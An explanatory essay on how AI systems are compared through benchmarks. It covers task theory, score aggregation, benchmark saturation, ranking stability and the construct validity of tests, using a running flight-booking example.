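# Comparing AI systems across tasks, and testing them for tasks no one anticipated

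## What is a task, and what does it mean to choose benchmarks ad hoc?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a scoring rule that turns a system's answers into a number. People who build, buy and regulate AI systems use these numbers to compare systems. Every benchmark covers the tasks its makers picked, such as repairing software, answering physics questions or booking flights. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) objected that researchers choose tasks case by case, with no general account of what tasks consist of or how they relate to one another. Their objection depends on a few terms that the field uses loosely.

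### A trip to Lisbon

Thórisson and colleagues use "task" to mean a problem assigned to an agent, with states to reach or avoid, usually within limits on time and other resources. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book two seats from Copenhagen to Lisbon, landing before noon on Friday, for at most €600. The state to reach is a valid reservation for two people. The states to avoid include a double charge and a ticket in the wrong name, and the limits are the budget and the time left before the seats sell out. The task also includes how the agent learns of the problem, so "Get us to Lisbon cheaply" and a form with every field filled in are different tasks, even if the same reservation would satisfy both.

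The environment is everything the agent can act on or be affected by, and the rules for how those things change. For the trip, it includes the seats, the fares, the customer's bank card and the airline's website, as well as the rules that a seat sells only once and that the cheapest fare is non-refundable. A task and its environment together make a task-environment. The same request made on a quiet Tuesday and during a pilots' strike is one task in two environments, and an assistant that succeeds in the first may well fail in the second.

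Other writers use "task" more narrowly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) collects terms that evaluators already use, and it describes a task as typically a mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs. That definition fits an exam question, where the input is the question and the output is the answer. It fits the trip less well, because an agent that buys the wrong ticket at step three has changed what it can do at step four. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "task" to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, which test designers usually call an item.

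The Lisbon request becomes an item once somebody fixes its details and writes a check for success. The engineers' guide uses flight booking to show what that check should examine. An agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. A few hundred such items and a scoring rule make a benchmark, and the score is most often the percentage of items the system passed.

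That percentage depends on the mix of items. A task distribution specifies how likely each task is to come up, in a test or in use. An assistant might complete 90% of simple bookings and 40% of bookings that the customer changes halfway through. It would score 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but would succeed 85% of the time at an airline where nine requests in ten are simple. Anthropic therefore recommends, in its developer documentation, tests that mirror the "real-world task distribution". An airline can follow this advice because it has records of what its customers ask for.

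A task class is a set of tasks defined by stated properties instead of a list of its members. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) contains one for airline bookings. A language model designs the tests by filling in a short list of settings: how many actions the job may involve (one to six), how many passengers and bags there are, which cabin they want, whether the flight must be direct, and whether the customer wants the lowest fare, the earliest arrival or both. Each combination yields a task. The designer searches for settings at which a second model fails at a chosen rate. A language model also generated the list of settings, with notes on how each was expected to affect difficulty, so the class has stated properties but no theory of why those are the ones that matter.

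A booking bot may never need to handle tasks outside that class. A general AI system is one its makers intend for a wide range of tasks, including tasks they did not foresee. The customer with the Lisbon tickets may next ask it to contest a hotel bill in Portuguese, and then to find out why the travel expenses do not add up.

### How a set of items becomes a claim about a system

Benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they became the dominant method for evaluating machine-learning models. Two results show how influential they became. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the best AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods. This result helped cause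 an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped end the slump.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, gives the classic recipe for a benchmark: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders compete using the training set however they like, and rank their models on the test set.

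Testing agents that act over many steps requires building an environment as well as collecting data. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) combines real travel queries and user preferences with a sandbox, a closed test environment, that has ten travel tools. It stores the results of real tool calls so that later runs are repeatable. The agent can settle some requests alone. Others require it to draw out preferences the user has not stated, and the rest have no solution, which the agent is supposed to notice.

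A program, another model or people then grade the attempt. Anthropic's engineers consider an item good when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and they advise writing a reference solution to prove that the item is solvable. Items can still be flawed. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work at the command line, an agent could fail because the tests checked for its script at a location not given in the instructions. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the item's author had planned for.

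Since a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each item and must then decide how to summarize the attempts. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a booking, they could truthfully report either its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, which is about 98%, or its chance of succeeding all three times, which is about 42%.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, under the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test. With a different adapter it scored 99.9%, according to a news report (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's announcement led with the higher number. According to a footnote, the company's harness changes two settings to match real use better, and the changes do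 not specifically target this benchmark. That may be a fair defence, but a reader who sees only "99.9%" will attribute the score to the model alone.

That announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, is a good example of how developers report results in 2026. It has forty rows of results in nine groups, with columns for six models. Most rows are percentages. Two are composite indices, one measures accuracy in transcribing string quartets, and in five of the six rows on alignment a lower number is better. Many cells are blank. The figures in different columns may also come from different sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model notes that figures for rival models generally come from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards.

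The text above the tables makes broader claims than the scores beneath it. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's best computer use model", and Astra leads in all three rows of the table for that group, but the cells for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released days before, are empty. The opening line calls Astra the world's most intelligent model. Yet a row further down gives the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, and three Claude models score higher on it than Astra, at 65.7, 63.1 and 62.1 against 61.2. OpenAI could point to the many rows where Astra wins, but the tables give no basis for deciding which rows should count towards "intelligent". The company also presented the launch as an important step towards artificial general intelligence, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and that claim is even further removed from a percentage of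 items passed.

Readers make similar leaps when they compare scores from different benchmarks. The best system on *TREK* (2026), a trip-planning benchmark, produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the feasible requests. The paper cites a similar archived result, 46.0% on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, as a sign that its own test is difficult but not broken. But the first figure is the share of requests that received a complete itinerary satisfying many constraints at once, while the second is the share of conversations that left an airline's database in the right final state.

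Regulators read scores too; the EU's AI Act, as Carro and colleagues note, incorporates benchmarks in several key provisions.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares choosing benchmarks ad hoc to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has one room for things you find on a wall and another just for carrots, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the world outside.

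### What aircraft engineers know about their tests

Thórisson and colleagues instead draw a comparison with aeroplane design. An airline might need an aeroplane that can carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours. Engineers use physics to turn that job into design requirements, then simulate the design while varying the air pressure, wind speed, turbulence or runway length. They know what a higher wind speed or a steeper descent means for an aeroplane, so they can make sense of how it responds. The tests cover ordinary conditions and the limits of the range in which the aircraft is supposed to fly. Once it is in service, operators use the same quantities to help decide whether and how it flies on a given day.

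The method works because conditions in the test and in actual use are measured in the same units. A crosswind of twenty knots in the simulator is the same quantity as a crosswind of twenty knots at Lisbon airport. Most people would agree that the booking task gets harder with a third passenger, or with a customer who answers questions vaguely, but nobody can say how much harder in a unit that would also apply to a chess position or a legal brief.

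Benchmarks are ad hoc in the sense that their makers chose the tasks for local reasons, because the data existed, the answers were easy to check, or users had complained. An ad hoc benchmark may still have excellent items and careful grading. Anthropic's engineers tell product teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible advice for a team with a product to fix, but following it doesn't show how those tasks relate to anyone else's. The machine-learning researcher Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

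The aircraft comparison is limited because aeroplanes perform a narrow range of tasks and their engineers could build on mature physics. Thórisson and colleagues themselves point out that AI systems might meet a far greater range of tasks. The comparison therefore shows what AI evaluation lacks, but not whether anyone can supply it.

The examples given in 2016 of the "few tasks in current use" were board games and question answering. Researchers had also borrowed tests from human psychology. Many of these were pass-or-fail tests of whether a machine was truly intelligent, and no machine had passed one. Broader tests existed, but they used either a handful of hand-made video games or computer-generated tasks so close to random that they were hard to relate to anything in the real world.

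Benchmarks no longer cover only a few tasks. The capability tests in Anthropic's system card of September 2026 cover software engineering, legal work, chart reading, computer operation, protein design, organic chemistry and many other areas. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on tests in which models build interactive 3D scenes and control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra led both tests. It scored five points higher than its predecessor in the firm's overall index, but no higher in its index of coding agents.

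Most of this work is still narrow. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), most benchmarking to date has tested fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports, though it also lists bolder attempts, including a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Developers now also cite achievements that aren't part of any benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The number of tasks has grown enormously since 2016, and people still add them case by case.

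Choosing benchmarks ad hoc makes it hard to compare systems and to prepare for tasks no one anticipated. Scores on different tasks have no common unit, so 60% on one benchmark may be a greater or lesser achievement than 80% on another. If two systems have taken different tests, we can't rank them by their scores alone.

General AI systems will receive tasks whose details nobody knew when the tests were written, so evaluators cannot put those tasks into a benchmark in advance.

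As a remedy, Thórisson and colleagues propose a task theory, a general account of the properties of tasks, with formal definitions, that would let researchers compare tasks, break them down and construct new ones. Evaluators could then work with classes of tasks, and judge a system's fitness for a particular task from the properties that task shares with others, without having seen its specifics.

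## Why can scores on two different tasks not be compared?

The percentage of items a system passes depends on how capable the system is and how hard the items are, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose system A solves 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while system B solves 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. If A takes a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76%. If B takes a test with 30 easy items and 70 hard ones, it scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50 = 63.5%. B is better at both kinds of item but gets the lower score because its test has more hard ones.

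| System | Easy items | Hard items | Test 1 (80 easy, 20 hard) | Test 2 (30 easy, 70 hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 41% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 86% | 63.5% |

If both had taken the same test, B would have won by 10 points on the first or 22.5 on the second. The comparison can mislead even when the mix of items isn't extreme. B scores below A's 76% whenever fewer than 58 in every 100 items on B's test are easy.

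Separate scores for easy and hard items would solve the problem if someone had sorted the items of both tests by the same standard, but nobody has such a standard for flight bookings and chemistry questions. Even within one benchmark, it can be unclear which items are hard, because different systems fail on different items. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) compiled task-by-task results for eight agent benchmarks and measured how closely success on one task correlated with success on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same agents did well on both tasks, and 0 would mean that there was no connection. The average correlation between two tasks in the same benchmark ranged from 0.03, on a test of using websites, to 0.30, on Terminal-Bench. Some of that disagreement is noise, since on most of these benchmarks each agent tried each task only once. Still, correlations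 this low give little support to the idea that every item has one difficulty that holds for all agents.

### Averages and elections

Giving every system the same tests and averaging the results removes the difference in mix, but the average still depends on the units in which each test reports its scores. Say system P scores 80 on one test and 60 on another, and system Q scores 65 and 72. P leads on the plain mean, 70 to 68.5. But suppose the second test consists of true-or-false questions, so random guessing would average 50, while on the first test it would score 0. The usual correction subtracts the guessing score and divides by the range between that score and the maximum. On the second test, P's 60 becomes (60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.20, and Q's 72 becomes 0.44. On the first, their scores become 0.80 and 0.65. The new means are 0.50 for P and 0.545 for Q, so Q leads.

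P leads by 15 points on the first test and Q by 12 on the second, so P is ahead overall. The correction doubles Q's lead to 24, which puts Q ahead even though neither system's answers have changed. Any adjustment that stretches the second test's scale by more than a quarter also puts Q ahead. The correction for guessing does this whenever guessing earns more than 20%, such as the 25% it earns on ordinary questions with four options.

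The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that a system which doesn't know the answer picks at random. It also doesn't show whether a point on one test is as hard to earn as a point on the other. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that if progress is easier on one task, a plain average gives more credit for working on that task.

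Zhang and Hardt treat a benchmark that combines many tasks as an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task, typically by computing a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. This second method seems to avoid the problem of comparing scores across tasks, because an order has no units.

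Combining rankings instead of scores has a different defect. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions, and Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. The method should accept any pattern of results. It should put model X above model Y whenever every task does, and no single task should determine the outcome. The order of X and Y should depend only on how the tasks rank those two, not on which other models are included. Win rates violate this last condition.

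A small example from the paper shows how. Three models compete on nine tasks. They finish in the order X, Y, Z on four tasks, Y, Z, X on three, and Z, X, Y on two. X and Y each win 10 of their 18 pairwise contests and share first place, while Z wins 7. Then a fourth model, W, joins. The order of X, Y and Z stays the same on every task, but W finishes ahead of X on three tasks and never finishes ahead of Y. Y now has 19 wins and X has 16 (the paper prints 17, which gives the same order), so Y leads alone. A developer could therefore overtake a rival without improving its own model, if another suitable model joined the leaderboard.

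To find out how much this matters in practice, Zhang and Hardt measured the diversity and sensitivity of seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Diversity is how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random. Sensitivity is how far changes that ought to be irrelevant can move the overall ranking. For the averaging benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards the guessing level but keeps the models in the same order, so it has the opposite effect to the guessing correction. An algorithm searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most.

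The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 among those that average scores. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that mixes mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst-case noise reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the noise reversed 12% of pairs. For the win-rate benchmarks, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and added others from the rest of the table. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was weaker there, at 0.61, but on more than half of the eleven benchmarks at least one leading model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

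These are worst cases found by a search algorithm, and in some of them nearly all of a task's labels were random. Milder noise has less effect, but 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM could still change places when at least half of the labels on every task had to remain intact. General AI systems seem to call for diverse benchmarks, but those are the benchmarks whose overall rankings depend most on arbitrary choices about units and which systems are included.

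### The argument against one test for everyone

Thórisson and colleagues approached the problem by asking what a fair comparison would require. Their argument of 2016 goes roughly as follows.

1. An agent's result depends on the task, the environment and the agent itself. To credit a difference in results to the agents, evaluators must hold the task and the environment constant.
2. To compare all AI systems, the field would therefore need a standard set of tests that every system takes unmodified.
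3. Every system would have to be able to take those tests, and the tests would have to separate every pair of systems.
4. No test can do both.
5. Even if the field agreed on a standard set today, it would go out of date as systems improved, and specialists built for the test would win it.

With the task theory they propose instead, each system could take tests in its "natural habitat", and the results would still be comparable.

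The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Thórisson and colleagues support with little more than the remark that it is "clearly an impossibility". That was natural to write in 2016, when programs that played board games and programs that answered questions could not attempt each other's tasks. Their conclusion was about systems whose capabilities hardly overlapped.

Language models have removed much of that obstacle, because they take in text and return text, so nearly all of them can take the same test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ran 61 models on the same 24 benchmarks with the same software. The largest model had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) A shared test is now easy to arrange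 for the systems that most people compare, although a chess engine or a warehouse robot still can't take these tests.

Holding the task constant is harder. A different harness can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Spending also varies, and Ndzomga's figures show that evaluators control it loosely. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the cost of one task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at a high setting. If limits on resources are part of a task, two agents whose spending differs by a factor of 400 have arguably done different tasks, even if they saw the same bug report.

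The test must also separate every pair of systems, which it can fail to do by being too hard or too easy. Zhang and colleagues left out most of the benchmarks that require a model to write out its answer, partly because these were far too hard for small models such as GPT-2. At the easy end, current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and researchers regard it as essentially solved, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

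A very long test, with items from the trivial to the barely solvable, could in principle distinguish among weak models and among strong ones. So "impossibility" is too strong a word for systems that share an interface and differ mainly in how good they are. It fits P and Q better, because they have different strengths. A test will separate them, but which one comes first depends on how much of each kind of task the test's makers include.

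### Sixty benchmarks, and how many still separate the leaders

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well existing benchmarks distinguish the best models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model might spread them out again. Human performance is not part of the definition, and models that have all passed the human level may still differ measurably from one another.

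To measure saturation, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard by the gap's estimated statistical uncertainty. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is large. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of one point. The estimated uncertainty was 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

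The study applied the index to 60 widely used text-based benchmarks and recorded 14 properties that might explain differences in saturation, including a benchmark's age, the number of items, the languages covered, the form of the answers, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

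The "nearly half" figure depends on an unusual choice in the uncertainty estimate, which uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis. The 500 problems of Math-500 therefore count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the uncertainty would be about 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which falls in the study's "low" band, though an ordinary significance test would still fail to separate first place from fifth. Across the whole sample, Akhtar and colleagues report that this choice has little effect on the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them remain in the same band. The study is therefore more reliable on which benchmarks are more saturated than on the exact share that are saturated.

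The index also measures only how close the leading models' scores are to each other. LiveBench's makers regularly replace its questions so that models can't have seen them in training. Its index is 0.99, although its best models scored only about 79%. By the study's definition, that looks like stagnation.

Design choices that people often recommend as protection made less difference than one might expect.

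- **Private test data.** Benchmarks that kept their test data private were about as saturated as those that published it. But only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.
- **Expert authors.** Benchmarks with questions by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leaders after years of use. The study presents this as the design choice that helped. The evidence is suggestive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older and the fully synthetic ones newer.
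- **Written answers.** Asking for free-form answers in place of multiple choice had no measurable effect.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49 for the English-only ones.

In an analysis of all these properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. Longer tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. A longer test has a smaller estimated uncertainty, and therefore a lower index for the same gap. But more items also give a finer measurement.

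A standard battery goes out of date as its benchmarks become saturated, which can happen within two years. Of the study's benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. The leaderboards in the study's published examples date from when GPT-5 and Grok 4 led them, and developers have since released stronger models. Evaluators respond by revising their tests. The Artificial Analysis index, which many readers use as a shared battery, had reached version 5 by October 2026, when Lambert reviewed it.

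Saturation can be good news. If a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure, near-perfect scores across models may show that the models have mastered the task. The test is then no use for choosing between them, but the developers have achieved their goal.

### Specialists that look like generalists

In 2016, the worry about specialists was about programs built to win one test. A language model can become specialised less visibly, by training on material that resembles the test, while remaining general in every other respect. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it stopped using SWE-bench Verified because scores increasingly reflected how much a model had trained on the code repositories that the benchmark's tasks come from.

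Zhang and colleagues tested how far unequal preparation distorts comparisons. For every pair of benchmarks, they compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, meaning that any two models came out in the same order on both benchmarks roughly 76% of the time. Rankings were only slightly more similar when the benchmarks covered the same subject, with a tau of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests.

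The researchers then gave every model the same practice. Before each test, they fine-tuned all 61 models on that benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 separately trained versions. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It reached 0.84 for the mathematics tests and 0.74 for NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions that had been an outlier at 0.23.

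Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from differences in how well each model had been trained for each test. If the models had large and lasting differences in ability, a little extra training should not have brought their rankings so close together. The experiment only covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the tests were multiple choice. The method needs a training set of at least a thousand examples, and evaluators must be able to retrain the model. It also measures how good a model could become with more training. A company that wants to use a model as it comes would care more about the original scores, whether or not the model had been trained for the tests.

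The premise that seemed decisive in the 2016 argument, that no test could be usable by every system, mostly does not hold for language models. The additional points about obsolescence and specialists, which Thórisson and colleagues made in a single sentence, are now the best supported.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both ranking studies above, accepts most of the case against benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he lists the familiar complaints that benchmarks narrow research and invite gaming, that researchers overfit to them, and that the results transfer poorly to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes. He also grants the ethical objections, including that people who label the data receive little of the profit.

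Hardt replies that benchmarks have driven progress all the same, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine learning has advanced mainly through competition over leaderboards, so anyone who believes the progress is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. Hardt finds this surprising because statistical theory prescribed locking the test data away, since a test loses its value if people keep adjusting their models to it. Researchers instead put the data on the internet and reused it for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

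Hardt explains the success of benchmarks by separating scores from rankings. A model's accuracy on one set of images does not reliably predict its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models is much more consistent. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, which is far larger, and rankings on ImageNet carry over to many other sets. The toughest test used ImageNot, a collection of noisy material from the web that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything except size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

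That fits the first worked example. B scores 86% on one test and 63.5% on the other, so its score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other, but it beats A on both. A ranking carries over from test to test when one system is better on all of them, and neither P nor Q is. The image classifiers of the 2010s evidently resembled A and B. For language models the evidence is mixed. Their ranking reverses in about a quarter of comparisons when evaluators test them as they are, and in about an eighth after equal practice.

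Hardt doesn't claim that the old stability has survived. Developers now train models on huge amounts of internet text, so evaluators neither know nor control what was in a model's training data. Current benchmarks also combine many tasks, where the old ones had one each, so they run into the problems of voting. When models become better than the people who check their answers, evaluators can ask other models to judge, but those judges favour models similar to themselves. Hardt reports that once the tested model is as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Quanta Magazine sums up his position in 2026 as the belief that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

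Within a benchmark, agents' rankings are also easier to predict than their scores. Ndzomga asked whether an agent's result on some of a benchmark's tasks could predict its result on all of them, even if the agent was newer than the rest or ran inside unfamiliar software. With the best choice of tasks, the predicted order had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the true one under all five ways of dividing up the data. Predictions of scores were far less reliable, accounting for 90% of the variation in the easiest condition and 65% when the software around the model was new. On one benchmark of web tasks, they were worse than guessing the average. Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and keeps the order largely intact. Each prediction was made within a single benchmark, so it remains unknown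 whether the order would hold on a different one.

Rankings also can't order A and B in the first example, because they took different tests. Ordering them would require other systems that have taken both tests and can link the results, which is the idea behind the statistical attempts at a common scale. Even when a ranking is possible, it doesn't show how far apart the systems are or how well the best one performs. An airline that ranks four booking assistants learns which one to try first, but not whether that assistant will get 60% or 99% of its customers to Lisbon.

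## What does a benchmark score tell us beyond the benchmark?

Suppose the airline's best booking assistant scores 82% on a benchmark whose makers call it a test of planning. The vendor could claim from this score that the assistant completed 82% of the benchmark's bookings, that it is good at planning, or that it will cope with hotel disputes and expense reports. Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the next. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* advises researchers to state which inference they want to draw from a score, look for evidence for and against the conditions that inference depends on, and limit the claim to what the evidence supports.

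### Did the system really do this well?

Even the claim about the bookings needs a reliable grader. Ndzomga cites an analysis of ten widely used agent benchmarks. On seven of them, either a trivial agent could pass without the ability being tested, or the grader gave credit for incorrect work.

The answer key may also be wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks on social reasoning, morality and humour. On average, people's answers matched the "correct" ones 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would therefore often disagree with people. These are matters of opinion, so the result is weak evidence about answer keys in mathematics.

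The result should also be similar on a second run and on new items of the same kind. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports both checks for its own benchmark. Only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, but the overall scores from different runs had a correlation of at least 0.98. On tasks that the benchmark's makers had held back, scores differed by 2.7 points on average and the models ranked in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.87). This is good evidence about further tasks from the same makers, but it doesn't show what ability the tasks measure.

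A system can give the right answers on a benchmark without using the ability the benchmark is named after. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by removing or reversing the data that AI agents were supposed to analyse. The agents often noticed the change but kept their original answers, and they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit when the data was removed. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent draws its conclusions from data.

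### What psychologists mean by validity

Nobody can measure reasoning directly, the way they can measure height. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. Construct validity is the match between a test and the construct it is meant to measure, an idea that goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. As *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes, they held that the question of construct validity arises whenever people read a test as a measure of something they can't measure directly.

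A benchmark has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore doesn't test calculations with awkward numbers, and a high score on it is no evidence that a model can do such calculations.

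A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both patterns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how the models ranked on each. They excluded eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems.

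The capability benchmarks mostly ranked AI systems similarly, even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often agreed weakly or not at all, even when they were labeled as measuring the same concept, such as bias or refusal. Benchmarks with the same format, such as free answers graded by a language model, also tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as sharing a concept.

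A benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures, as with BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases.

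The overlap between reasoning and knowledge has another possible explanation. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, even though height doesn't measure vocabulary. Bigger and better-trained models may likewise improve at both reasoning and knowledge, so that separate tests produce the same ranking. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Even so, their results show that nobody can use these rankings to distinguish the two abilities, which is a problem for a developer who reports them as separate achievements.

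A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) asked whether four popular benchmarks of common sense predict how well 23 models do on eight other tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. They fitted predictions on five families of models and tested them on the sixth. Adding the common-sense scores to model size and scores on three unrelated benchmarks clearly improved the predictions for two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about physical events. The improved predictions accounted for 48% and 45% of the variation in accuracy. For sarcasm and a test of social and emotional inference, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a common-sense benchmark and one of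 the eight tasks.

The study also covered revised versions of the four benchmarks, whose makers had removed or reworded flawed questions. The revisions predicted performance on the other tasks no better than the originals did, and in one case much worse. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for its reworded version. The eight tasks were also multiple-choice tests, some with only a few dozen items, so even the successful predictions were from one test to another. It is still unknown whether the scores predict performance in actual use.

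### What 445 benchmark papers reported

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide evidence of this kind. The study began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, a team of 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One expert coded each paper, answering set questions about what the benchmark measured and about its tasks, scoring and claims. Two experts coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate.

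Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

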